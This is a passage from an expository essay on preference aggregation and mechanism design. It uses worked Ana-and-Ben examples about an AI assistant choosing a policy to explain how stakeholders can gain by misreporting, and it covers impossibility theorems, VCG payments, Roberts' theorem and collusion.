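On most of the scales so far, nobody collects the price that sets each person's unit. So a false report costs Ana or Ben no money directly, but it can change which policy wins.

Under min-max, C beats B by 1.3 to 1.2 if both people report honestly. Suppose Ben reports that C is worth 4 to him when it is really worth 6. He still reports 10 for his best policy and 0 for his worst, so his unit stays the same, but C's total falls to 1.1. B then wins, and Ben gets a policy worth 10 to him instead of one worth 6.

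Under mutual-worth scaling, B beats C by 1.2 to 0.7 if both stakeholders are honest. Ana prefers C, so she is the one who could gain by misreporting. Her unit depends only on the status quo, D, and her favourite policy, A, so misreporting B doesn't change it. If she reports B as −4 instead of 2, claiming that it would be worse for her than the status quo, B's total falls to 0.6. C then wins, and she gets 7 instead of 2.

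### Which outcomes can a liar obtain?

In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong considers any bargaining rule that depends only on the default point and two parties' reported utilities. Suppose Ana is honest and Ben knows her utilities. Call an outcome admissible if the rule would choose it for Ana and some possible partner. Armstrong proves that Ben can obtain any admissible outcome by reporting that partner's utilities as his own. In symbols, if f(a, b) is the rule's choice when Ana reports a and Ben reports b, the admissible outcomes are the values that f(a, b) takes as b varies, and Ben chooses b.

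How much a stakeholder can gain by lying depends on which outcomes are admissible. Under mutual worth, where neither of two parties can lose more than it could have gained, Ana can obtain B, C or D by lying to an honest Ben. She cannot obtain A, because Ben would lose 1.5 times his greatest possible gain. C is the best of the three for her, so she could not have done better with a different lie. Under min-max, she cannot gain by lying. When Ben reports honestly, B scores at least 1, and A can never score more than 1, so A can at best tie with B. Ana would rather have C for certain than any such tie.

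The Nash solution gives her more room to gain by misreporting. With lotteries, honest reports give her a gain of 3.5 over the status quo and Ben a gain of 2.8. If she reports B as −28, the chance of B falls from 70% to 10%, and C gets the other 90%. Her true gain rises to 6.5 and Ben's falls to 0.4. Her gain calculated from the false numbers is still 3.5, so the agreement looks no better for her than the honest one. Armstrong thinks this kind of lie counts most against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives up maximising anything in order to be fair but still lets the liar pick the outcome.

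A rule can still be safe from misreporting if honesty always gets each party the best outcome its report could produce. Suppose Ana wants policy A, Ben wants policy B, and a fair coin decides which of them chooses. Ben's report matters only if he wins the toss, and then he gets B by naming it, so he has no reason to lie. A rule is called strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting in any situation. Armstrong suspected that the only strategyproof bargaining rules are variants of this random dictatorship.

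Armstrong notes that if both parties lie to get their own way, they usually end up at the default point. Suppose that under mutual worth Ben tries to rule out C by reporting it as 2, while Ana tries to rule out B by reporting it as −11. All three options then score below zero (A −0.5, B −0.1 and C −0.3), so the assistant keeps the status quo, even though both people prefer B. These reports are not stable, because if Ana expects Ben to rule out C, she does better to tell the truth and accept B. Armstrong leaves open where several rounds of lying and counter-lying would settle.

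### What do the theorems rule out?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known result on this question in the 1970s. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states it for rules that select a single option from people's rankings without using chance. If more than two options can win, either one person is a dictator, who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, or someone can gain by misreporting in some situation. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

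*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) points out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also covers rules that use numbers. Suppose a person with no ties in their ranking changes their numbers but not their ranking, and the winner changes from x to y. They prefer the same one of these two options under both sets of numbers. If their true numbers select the one they like less, they would gain by reporting the other set. A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance therefore cannot respond to strength of preference.

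The min-max sum depends on the reported valuations and has no dictator, so with three or more options there must be cases where a stakeholder can gain by lying. With only two options, it is an ordinary majority vote, and nobody gains by lying.

More rules are strategyproof if they can use chance, but not many more. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. One kind uses only one person's ballot. The other limits the result to a pair of options fixed without regard to the ballots. For example, the operator could pick two policies at random and hold a majority vote between them. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorship is left. It picks one person, with a fixed chance for each, and selects that person's top choice.

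Gibbard also considered a stricter requirement, that there should never be another lottery everyone would prefer. Only an ordinary dictatorship meets it. Ana and Ben's coin flip fails because they would both prefer C for certain, which is worth 7 to her and 6 to him, while the coin flip is worth 6 to her and 5 to him.

This proof assumes that nobody ranks two options equally, but Ben does. Some strategyproof rules for ballots with ties are not among Gibbard's mixtures, such as a dictatorship in which a deputy chooses among the dictator's equal favourites. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no version of random dictatorship for ballots with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproof.

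Perhaps a rule that combined chance with people's actual numbers could do better. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper of 1980 that it could not, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a shorter proof. They assume the following:

- There are at least three options, and finitely many.
- Everyone maximises expected utility and has a single favourite.
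- People may otherwise have any utilities, which the rule receives on a scale from 0 to 1.
- If everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses it for certain (unanimity).

Under these assumptions, the strategyproof rules are exactly the random dictatorships.

For two people, the proof starts with a case where Ben likes Ana's favourite, A, almost as much as his own favourite, B. If he claimed A as his favourite, unanimity would guarantee him A. An honest report has to serve him at least as well, so the rule must put almost all the probability on A and B. The split between them cannot depend on the rest of Ana's numbers, because she would otherwise report whichever numbers gave A the best chance. The remaining steps show that the same split applies whatever the two favourites are and however strongly each person prefers theirs.

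Dutta and colleagues found an exception when people cannot notice differences in utility below a certain size. Other strategyproof rules then exist, but as that size shrinks towards zero, they approach random dictatorship wherever they converge. Rules that collect real payments are a separate matter because they rely on the assumption that everyone values money in the same simple way.

### Why strength of preference has a price

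A rule can get people to reveal how strongly they feel if it gives up unanimity. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use an example by Feige and Tennenholtz called the quadratic lottery. It reads one person's report on three options. If r is the reported value of the middle option, on a scale where the favourite is 1 and the least favourite is 0, the chances are

favourite: (4 − r²)/6

middle option: (1 + 2r)/6

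least favourite: (1 − r)²/6

If the middle option is really worth α to this person, their expected utility is (4 − r² + α + 2αr)/6, which is highest when the report r equals α. Raising the report slightly makes the middle option more likely. A share r of that extra chance comes from the favourite and the rest, 1 − r, from the least favourite. So the person is trading a gamble between the other two for the middle option, and should stop raising the report when the gamble and the middle option are equally good. The same comparison put C at 7 on Ana's scale.

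The person gives up some chance of getting their favourite, rather than money. If α is 0.5, the favourite has only a 62.5% chance and the least favourite has about 4%, even if everyone else in the group has the same preferences. Ben gave up no such chance when he misreported his view of C under min-max.

### How much does a truthful rule give up?

For Ana and Ben, using a fair random dictatorship to prevent lying would reduce the total more than Ben's lie does. The random dictatorship has an expected min-max total of 1.1, or 85% of C's 1.3. When Ben lies under the ordinary min-max rule, B wins with a true total of 1.2, or 92%.

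Random dictatorship can do far worse, because it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters have 1,000 different favourites and the same second choice. If the second choice is worth 0.9 to everyone and each voter values other people's favourites at 0, random dictatorship gives the group a total value of 1, while the second choice would give it 900.

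Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen ask what share of the best possible min-max total a strategyproof rule can guarantee, however people's preferences turn out. These are their figures for three options and a large number of voters:

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Choose an option at random | 0.333 |
| Random dictatorship | about 0.5 |
| Majority vote between two random options | about 0.5 |
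| Best rule that reads one random voter's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses everyone's rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best rule that reads one random voter's numbers | more than 0.660 |

The last figure comes from mixing the quadratic lottery with random dictatorship, so using strength of preference helps a little. But Hylland's theorem implies that every strategyproof rule that does better than random dictatorship sometimes rejects an option that everyone ranks first.

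With many options, the guarantees become very small. For m options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe a rule that guarantees a share of at least 0.37/m^(3/4). Three quarters of the time, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it picks a voter at random and then picks at random from that voter's top √m options. With 100 options, the guarantee is about 1.2%, compared with 1% for ignoring the voters and always picking at random. With enough voters, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than a constant divided by m^(2/3).

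Much less is known about rules that use numbers. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that none of them can guarantee 94% with three or more options and three or more people. Their proof uses this example:

| Person | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach 94% of X's total, the rule has to choose X at least 54% of the time, which gives the first person an expected utility of at most 0.84. If he claims that X is worth almost nothing to him, X's total falls to 1.6, below Y's total of 2. To reach 94% of Y's total, the rule then has to favour Y so heavily that he gets at least 0.88, so he gains by lying. Ben's lie under min-max works the same way, since both men understate how much they value a compromise to get their favourite.

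The true ceiling may be well below 94%. If people are allowed to value two options equally, the ceiling for any strategyproof rule falls towards zero as the number of options grows. But these figures are for the worst combination of preferences, and Ana and Ben's 85% suggests that rules can do much better in ordinary cases.

### What happens when everyone lies?

An operator could also keep the min-max sum and accept that people will lie. This sum is used in range voting, where people score each option from 0 to 1.

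In a large group, one person's scores matter only when two options are nearly tied. Raising an option's score changes its chance of winning roughly in proportion to the increase, so if a small increase helps the voter, a larger one helps more. The best score for almost every option is then 0 or 1, and range voting turns into approval voting, in which people say which options they accept. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes this in a post excerpted by Habryka (2020), in *Comparing Utilities*, and considers approval voting a fairly good method.

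If every pair of options is equally likely to be close, a voter should approve of each option they value more than the average option. Ana would approve of A and C, and Ben would approve of B, C and D. C wins with two approvals, as it did with honest reports. If a random draw breaks ties, neither of them can gain by changing their scores, even if they know the other's scores. Ben's earlier lie worked because Ana was honest. Once she exaggerates how much she likes C, he can no longer make B win outright.

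*Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) studies what happens when a stock of goods is divided by the min-max sum and people can lie about their utilities. Each person may report any utility function that rises with the amount received and never rises faster as the amount grows. The paper compares the result with a market in which everyone has the same income and nobody may plan to buy more of a good than exists. The divisions this market would produce from people's true utilities are also equilibrium outcomes when people can lie, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own report while the others keep theirs. Under some further conditions, no other division can result from an equilibrium in which nobody chooses a report at random.

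Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100. Ana values every dollar equally, and Ben's utility is the square root of the amount he gets. Honest reports give her $75 and him $25. If Ben claims that he values each of the first $99 equally and hardly cares about the last one, he gets $99. Ana can protect herself by claiming to care only about her first $50, and Ben can then do no better than make the same claim. Each gets $50, so the lies have mostly removed the effect of strength of preference. If the full $100 is worth 1 to each of them, the total of their true valuations falls slightly, from 1.25 to 1.21.

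Sobel's result doesn't apply directly to an assistant that must adopt a single policy, because Ana and Ben can't split a policy the way they could split money.

### Does variance scaling resist lying?

Someone who exaggerates under variance scaling also raises the variance of their report, so the rule divides by a larger number. Demski says this makes the method strategyproof if everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are.

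There is a good argument behind Demski's claim. Let u be Ben's true utilities and v his report, and suppose he thinks the chance of a close contest between policies j and k is proportional to qⱼqₖ. If his influence is small, the expected benefit of his report is proportional to

Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼ qₖ (vⱼ − vₖ)(uⱼ − uₖ)

The rule fixes the variance of his report, which is half of

Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼ qₖ (vⱼ − vₖ)²

If the q's in the two formulas are the same, a stakeholder benefits most when the gaps in his report are proportional to his true gaps, so he should report honestly. Exaggerating one gap would leave less variance for the others, where it would benefit him more.

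The argument fails if Ben's q's differ from the designer's, because the rule uses the designer's q's while Ben's benefit depends on his own. It fails, for example, if Ben knows Ana's report, because he then knows that the contest is between B and C. Under variance scaling with 100 credits each, honest reports gave C 3.54 and B 2.83. If Ben reports C as 4 instead of 6, B wins by 3.46 to 1.45. Reporting C as 5 would also make B win, whereas under min-max it would only produce a tie. Variance scaling is therefore not strategyproof in the usual sense, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others report.

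Demski also passes on a warning from Jameson Quinn, who works on voting theory. Quinn told him that in practice voters are far from sharing beliefs about election results, and that variance scaling (in the form of quadratic voting) encourages an especially bad kind of strategic voting. Demski says he didn't understand the full justification.

Ana and Ben's case suggests one way it could go wrong. If Ben is convinced that only B and C have a chance, his best use of 100 credits is to buy 7.07 votes for B and 7.07 against C, which leaves no credits to oppose A. If Ana votes honestly, A wins with 6.63 votes to B's 3.60, and Ben gets his worst policy. Under min-max, the same belief would lead him to score B at 1 and C at 0, but he could still score A at 0 without changing those scores. B would then win 1.2 to 1.0.

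Quinn also objected that a voting method should be judged mainly by how good its results are for people, with resistance to lying only one part of that. The figures for Ana and Ben support him, since the strategyproof rule did worse than min-max did even when someone lied. Demski came to think min-max was probably better in practice than variance. That seems reasonable where people know a lot about each other, though the case for variance is stronger if everyone is about equally ignorant.

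### Do hidden utilities, larger groups or inspection help?

Armstrong lists four responses to lying. One is to use only rules that are hard to exploit, which he calls a "counsel of despair" because it gives up most of the gains from trade. The other three, which he says people commonly use, are to hide one's own utilities, to deal with many parties at once, and to find out what the other side really wants.

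Ben's lie depended on knowing Ana's numbers. Suppose he thinks she might instead value B at 0 and C at 5. Honest reports would then give him C, which is worth 6 to him, but reporting C as 4 would produce a tie between A and B, worth 5 to him on average. He risks losing 1 for the chance of gaining 4, so the lie is still worthwhile if he thinks her actual numbers are more than a quarter as likely as the alternative. Secrecy makes lying less attractive here, but it may not stop him. Both of them also need to keep their numbers secret, because if Ana learns Ben's while hiding her own, she can exploit him.

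Having many parties has much the same effect, because it is hard to invent one false utility function that exploits all of them. In a group of thousands, Ben will rarely change the outcome, so he has little to gain from lying. But he also has little to lose, as does everyone else, which is how range voting becomes approval voting. A reader of Armstrong's post noted that sellers often avoid the problem of misreporting by posting a price instead of asking what each buyer would pay. Buyers then gain nothing by misstating their valuations, but some walk away from deals that would have benefited both sides. Armstrong adds that many bargains are repeated, so someone who exploits others too often can lose their trust.

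Inspection could be more effective, even if it isn't very accurate. If the operator has seen Ben choose C over a coin flip between A and B, then C must be worth more than 5 to him, so his report of 4 is false. Under min-max, no report above 5 would make B win. More generally, if one party lies but keeps every number within ε of the truth on the 0-to-1 scale, the reported totals are also within ε of the true ones, so the true total of the winning option is at most 2ε below the best available. This partly answers Armstrong's open question of whether small lies have only small effects. The bound limits the loss in the total, but not the loss to each person. Ben's lie about C moved one number by 0.2 on this scale, and Ana's result fell from 7 to 2.

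Armstrong suggests inspecting the other side's code, history and reactions, and refusing to trade with anyone who makes this difficult. But a party that knows it is being watched can mislead through its behaviour as well as its words, and a language model might do either. Demski raises the further problem that a party unable to misreport its preferences may have a reason to change them. If Ben could really make himself dislike C, an inspector would find that his report was true, and B would still win.

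## Can payments that are really collected make the truth the best report?

Ben's lie under min-max cost him nothing. The operator could change that by collecting real money, and the impossibility theorems of Gibbard, Satterthwaite and Hylland would then no longer apply, because they assume that no money changes hands. Getting around them requires a strong assumption about how people value money. If the assistant adopts policy a and a party pays p, the party's final position has to be worth

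v(a) − p

where v(a) is what the policy is worth to the party in dollars. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. They exclude wealth effects, so Ana's next dollar has to matter as much to her after she has paid $800 as before.

### Charging each party for the harm it causes

The idea is easiest to see in an auction of a single item. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains why the obvious payment rules fail there. If the highest bidder gets the item free, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them and has to guess how much less. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $10 and $8, the winner pays $8. A bidder's own bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding less than the item is worth to her can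 only make her lose it at a price she would have been glad to pay, and bidding more can only make her win it at a price above its worth to her.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to any choice among options. The operator adds up the reported dollar values and adopts the policy with the highest total. It could then make honesty worthwhile by paying each party the total value that everyone else reported for that policy. Ana would end up with her own value for the policy plus Ben's reported value. The mechanism maximises this same total when she reports honestly, so a false report could not leave her better off.

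These payments would be expensive. Under policy A, for example, the operator would owe Ben $1,000. But it can also charge each party any amount that doesn't depend on that party's own report, since the party can do nothing to change it. The usual choice is the highest total the others could have had if the party had not taken part. The net charge is then

charge = (others' highest possible total) − (others' total under the chosen policy)

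which is the loss that the party causes the others.

Under the dollar values, A wins with $1,000. Without Ana, the assistant would have adopted B, which is worth $200 to Ben. A is worth nothing to him, so Ana pays the $200 he loses. Ben pays nothing, because the assistant would have adopted A without him too.

The proof that honesty is always a best choice is short. Take any party and any set of reports from the others, honest or not. Let O(x) be the others' reported total for policy x, and let H be the highest value O can take. Suppose an honest report leads to policy a and a false one leads to b. The party ends up with

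v(a) + O(a) − H if it is honest

v(b) + O(b) − H if it lies

Given the honest report, the mechanism chose a because v(a) + O(a) is at least as large as v(b) + O(b). H is the same in both lines, so the lie can't leave the party better off.

One can also think of the mechanism as giving each party a price list. The other parties' reports set a price for each policy, and the party gets whichever policy is best for it at those prices. Nisan shows that every strategyproof mechanism with payments works this way.

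| Policy | Price to Ana | Ana's value minus price | Price to Ben | Ben's value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $800 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $200 | $800 | −$600 |
| C | $80 | $620 | $300 | −$180 |
| D | $80 | −$80 | $1,000 | −$880 |

A is the best entry on both lists. Ben can still get B by reporting that it is worth $900 to him. B then wins by $1,100 to $1,000, but he pays $800 for something worth $200 to him.

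### Why these charges do not work with min-max scaling

A designer who worries that Ana's dollars count for too much might combine VCG charges with min-max scaling. The operator would divide each party's reported dollars by that party's reported range, choose the policy with the highest scaled total, and convert the charges back into dollars. C would win by 1.3 to 1.2, as before. Without Ben, Ana's scaled value would be 1 instead of 0.7, so Ben causes her a loss of 0.3. Multiplying that loss by his $200 range gives him a charge of $60.

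But suppose Ben divides all his reports by ten, claiming that B is worth $20 to him and that C and D are worth $12. His scaled values stay the same, so C still wins, but he pays only $6 because his reported range is now $20. Ana can reduce her $400 charge the same way. A strategyproof mechanism may charge different prices for different policies, but the price Ben pays for a given policy can't depend on his own report.

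Changing the charges wouldn't help, because the problem is how min-max chooses the policy. Suppose Ben reports $0 for A, $20 for B, $8 for C and $12 for D. After scaling, this is the same as his earlier lie about C, so B wins. Let p be the extra amount he must pay for B over C. Ben truly values B at $80 more than C, so p must be at least $80, or he would gain by sending the false report. But the same report could be someone else's honest one. That person values B at only $12 more than C, so p must be at most $12, or they would gain by sending Ben's true report instead, and no charge meets both conditions.

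Nisan calls the general requirement weak monotonicity. If a change in one party's report moves the decision from C to B, the party's reported value for B must not have fallen relative to its reported value for C. Min-max violates this requirement, because Ben moved the decision to B while reducing the difference between his reported values for B and C from $80 to $12.

The operator can still weight people differently if it sets the weights without using their reports. Suppose each of Ben's dollars counts five times as much as one of Ana's. The weighted totals are 1,000 for A, 1,200 for B, 1,300 for C and 600 for D, so C wins. Ben's charge is Ana's loss of $300 divided by 5, or $60, the same as he would have paid under min-max. This time, if he divides his reports by ten, A wins with 1,000 against 760 for C. He then gets nothing, whereas an honest report would have left him $60 better off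 after the charge.

The weights have to come from something other than the reports, such as tax records or a political decision about whose dollars should count for more. If Ana's report set Ben's weight and Ben's report set Ana's, each person could still change the ratio between the weights, which is what matters. Using this year's reports to set next year's weights would only delay the problem.

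### Which rules can payments support?

The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that weighted sums are essentially the only choice. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem for mechanisms that don't use chance. Assume that

- there are at least three options, and finitely many;
- each party's preferences are quasi-linear;
- a party may assign any dollar value, positive or negative, to each option;
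- every option wins for some set of reports.

If such a mechanism is strategyproof, it must choose the option that maximises

λ₁v₁(a) + λ₂v₂(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) − κ(a)

Each λ is a fixed, nonnegative weight, and at least one is positive. Each κ is a fixed adjustment to one option's score. If the rule has to treat all the options alike, the adjustments drop out and only the weighted sum is left.

If the operator thinks policy A carries risks for other people, it can announce a $200 handicap on A before anyone reports. C then wins by $820 to $800, and honest reporting is still best for both Ana and Ben.

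Roberts' formula is nearly the same as Harsanyi's, but Harsanyi started from what is good for the group and Roberts from what people have reason to report. Like Harsanyi's theorem, Roberts' does not determine the weights. It even allows a dictatorship, in which one person has all the weight.

The assumption that values can be of any size matters. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people and three options, in which every value lies between 0 and 1. Their rule normally picks the option with the highest total value, after applying a handicap to one option. But whenever one particular person prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and the other prefers b to c by at least 0.5, it picks c, even if b has the higher total. Suitable payments make this rule strategyproof, although it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. They prove that there are no such exceptions if the rule must treat all options alike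 and each person's possible values form an open interval that is the same for every option. With only two options, payments can make many other rules strategyproof.

Versions of the theorem also exist for some preferences that are not quasi-linear. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) replaces dollar values with willingness to pay, which is zero for at least one option and never negative. It also requires that no party is worse off for taking part and that the operator never pays anyone. It finds that, for a class of preferences it calls parallel domains, the rule must maximise a weighted sum of willingness to pay, with the same kind of handicaps.

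### Who gets the money?

The $200 that Ana pays can't go to Ben. If it did, he could gain by reporting B as worth $799. A would still win by $1,000 to $999, and he would collect $799 from Ana instead of $200. So a VCG mechanism can't pass Ana's charge on to Ben to reproduce the earlier deal, in which she compensated him with $250.

Even if Ben gets none of the money, strategyproofness guarantees only that he can't gain by lying. It gives him no positive reason to be honest about B. He might report it as $799 out of spite, since doing so costs him nothing and raises Ana's charge by $599.

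The operator could keep the $200 or give it to someone who had no part in the decision. If it keeps the money, it benefits from high charges. Either way, Ana and Ben lose $200 between them. That leaves them with a total of $800, less than the $820 that C would have given them without payments.

Laffont and Green (1977) showed in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that every mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy and leads to an efficient decision belongs to the class proposed by Theodore Groves. These mechanisms use the payments described above, plus or minus amounts that don't depend on the party's own report. This rules out most alternatives for finding a better set of charges that always cancel out. Holmstrom (1979) proved that Laffont and Green's result also holds when people's possible values are restricted, as long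 as any one set of values can change smoothly into any other.

The charges in this class can't always add up to zero. Suppose there are two parties, Ana and Ben. Ana pays an amount that depends only on Ben's report, minus Ben's value for the chosen policy. Ben pays an amount that depends only on Ana's report, minus Ana's value for that policy. For the two payments to cancel out, the highest total value must always equal an amount that depends only on Ben's report plus an amount that depends only on Ana's.

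Suppose each of them might gain or lose $100 from a change to the assistant, among other possibilities. The highest total is $200 if both would gain. It is $0 if both would lose, because the assistant then stays as it is, and also $0 if one would gain and the other lose. If the total could be split in the required way, the totals for the two cases in which they agree would add up to the same amount as the totals for the two in which they disagree. But the sums are $200 and $0, so the total can't be split that way.

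The operator can also collect too little. In one of Nisan's examples, a government builds a public project if its total value to citizens exceeds its cost. Suppose an upgrade to the assistant costs $100 and is worth $80 to Ana and $70 to Ben. The upgrade goes ahead because its total value, $150, exceeds its cost. Ana pays $30, the part of the cost that Ben's $70 doesn't cover, and Ben pays $20, the part that Ana's $80 doesn't cover. The operator collects only $50 of the $100 cost, although Ana and Ben would both have paid more.

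### Paying for expected harm

In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. Each party has beliefs about what the others' values might be. The operator pays each party what the others can expect to get from the decision, given that party's report and these beliefs. With two parties, each one's payment comes from the other, so the payments always balance.

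Suppose everyone expects Ben to have his actual values, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that Ana has hers. If she doesn't, each policy is worth a tenth as much to her, and policy B wins with $220.

Ben's honest report leads to A if Ana's values are high, which is worth $1,000 to her, and to B if they are low, which is worth $20 to her. Ana owes him the average, $510. If her values are high, her report leads to A, which is worth nothing to Ben, so he owes her nothing. If they are low, her report leads to B, and he owes her the $200 that B is worth to him.

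| | Ana's values are high | Ana's values are low |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A | B |
| Ana pays Ben, net | $510 | $310 |
| Ana's final position | $490 | −$290 |
| Ben's final position | $510 | $510 |

Ben can't expect to gain by lying if he has the same beliefs as everyone else and thinks Ana is honest. He could claim, for instance, that no policy is worth anything to him. A would then win in both cases, and Ana would owe him the average of $1,000 and $100, which is $550. He would end up with $550 if her values are high and $350 if they are low. The average is $450, less than the $510 he gets by being honest. But if he has found out that her values are high, lying would gain him $40. Under VCG, learning Ana's values would have given him no reason to lie.

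The table also shows that Ana can lose by taking part. If her values are low, she pays $310 for a policy worth $20 to her, when the status quo would have cost her nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, note that in this kind of mechanism some people may expect to do worse than if no trade took place. An operator could use it only if people had to take part, or if they signed up before they knew their own values.

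### What if either party can refuse?

Refusal is a problem for VCG too. Ben pays nothing when A wins, but he loses the status quo, D, which is worth $120 to him. Suppose he can insist on D, and the only question is whether to replace it with A. Ana is then like a buyer who values the change at $1,000, and Ben is like a seller who loses $120 from it.

To make honesty a dominant strategy for both, with no payments if nothing changes, the operator has to charge Ana $120 and pay Ben $1,000, so it must put in $880 of its own. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* recounts that Vickrey noticed this in 1961, when he wrote that a marketing agency using such a scheme would have to pay suppliers more than it received from buyers.

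Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether the weaker kind of honesty would remove the need for a subsidy. They considered one buyer and one seller of a single object, each of whom knows only their own value. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. Both people are risk neutral, and either can walk away if they expect to lose. They proved that if the two ranges overlap, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can ensure that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more. This result covers every set of bargaining rules, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by a mechanism in which both people report their values honestly.

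They also calculated the size of the problem when both values are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. If the range is $0 to $1,000, the subsidy must average at least $167 per negotiation. Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these have the least to gain, so it still achieves 84% of the possible benefit.

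In a simple trading game, the buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, both misstate their values. If a change is worth $1,000 to Ana and costs Ben $120, she offers $750, he asks for $330, and they trade at $540. If the change were worth only $300 to Ana, she would offer $283. That is below Ben's price, so they would not trade, even though the change would be worth $180 more to her than it would cost him.

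The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If everyone knew that the change was worth at least $500 to Ana and cost Ben at most $400, a fixed price of $450 would always work. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that the result also depends on who owns what at the start. When the ranges of possible values overlap, efficient bargaining is impossible if one side owns everything, but it is often possible if both own a share and have equal bargaining power. This is a reason to give Ana and Ben each some of the assistant's working time at the start, instead of having one buy it all from the other.

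Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility also depends on quasi-linear preferences, and that efficient trade can be possible if wealth effects are large enough or people are sufficiently risk-averse. The problem also shrinks in large markets. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that a trader who can't affect the market price has no reason to hide their true value. But two people sharing an assistant are very far from a large market.

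### What if a party cannot pay?

Even without a right of refusal, the mechanism needs parties that can pay what they owe. Suppose A is worth $1,000 to Ana, but she can raise only $150 this month. If she reports honestly, A wins and she owes $200, which she can't pay.

The operator might respond by limiting every report to the cash a party has, but this would give Ana a reason to lie. The closest she can come to an honest report is then $150 for each of A, B and C. B wins with $350, and she pays nothing for a policy worth $200 to her. If she instead reports $0 for B, C wins by $270 to $200. She pays $80, which she can afford, and her net gain is $620 instead of $200.

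She might be able to pay in something other than cash, such as her share of the assistant's working time. In the earlier example where each of them owns 50 hours a month, the policies are worth the following in hours:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| C | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| D | 0 | 24 | 24 |

B wins. A is worth 20 hours to Ana and B only 4, so Ben pays the difference of 16 hours, which is well within his share. Honesty is best here too, provided that the value each of them places on an hour doesn't depend on how many they have left. But A won when they paid in dollars, so choosing the currency also means choosing how much each person counts. Ben's 16 hours can't simply go to Ana, for the same reason that her $200 couldn't go to him.

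### Can two accounts beat the mechanism?

The proof that honest reporting is best deals with one party at a time, so it doesn't cover two parties who coordinate their reports or one person who pretends to be two.

Suppose Ben opens a second account with the assistant, and each of his accounts reports that B is worth $1,200 and everything else is worth nothing. Counting Ana's $200, B wins with $2,600. To set the first account's charge, the operator works out what would have happened without it. B would still have won, with $1,400 from Ana and the second account against A's $1,000. The first account therefore caused no loss and pays nothing, and the same is true of the second. Ben gets a policy worth $200 to him for free, while Ana gets $200 of value instead of the $800 she would have had after paying her charge.

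Any report above $800 from each account would have been enough, but Ben had to know Ana's values to be sure of that. If A were worth $2,000 to her, B would still win, but each account would owe $600, and Ben would pay $1,200 for something worth $200. He could make such a loss less likely by reporting far larger numbers. The greater danger for him is that Ana also uses two accounts. If each of hers reports $1,200 for A and nothing for the rest, A and B tie. If B wins the tie, each of Ben's accounts owes $1,200, or $2,400 in all.

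Two real people can do the same thing. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two radio spectrum licences in which one bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for just one. Two smaller bidders each value one licence at $0.5 billion. The large bidder wins if everyone bids honestly, but if the smaller bidders each bid $2 billion, they each win a licence and pay nothing. One company bidding under two names would get the same result.

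An agreement to misreport can hold here, even though agreements to fix bids often collapse because each member does better by breaking them. Suppose Ben makes his agreement with a friend who has the same values as he does, and the friend reports $1,200 for B as promised. If Ben goes back to honest reports, B still wins and he still pays nothing, so he gains nothing by breaking his word. His friend would then owe $600, because A would have won without the friend's report. The same holds with their roles reversed, so neither gains by breaking the agreement.

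Ausubel and Milgrom find that these weaknesses never arise in auctions where every bidder regards the items as substitutes. That result doesn't apply when everyone has to share a single policy, so the operator has to know who is behind each account. This is easy in a household but much harder for an online service with free accounts. Counting similar reports as one wouldn't solve the problem, because if many real people want B, then B should win and none of them should pay for it.

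## Do people tell the truth when it pays them to?

The proof that VCG charges make honesty the best choice assumes that Ana and Ben understand the mechanism and know what each policy is worth to them. In experiments, people often misunderstand the mechanism and are unsure what the options are worth to them. The charges address lying for gain, but people can still report wrong figures because they misunderstand the rules or have no settled value to report.

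### Asking one person for one price

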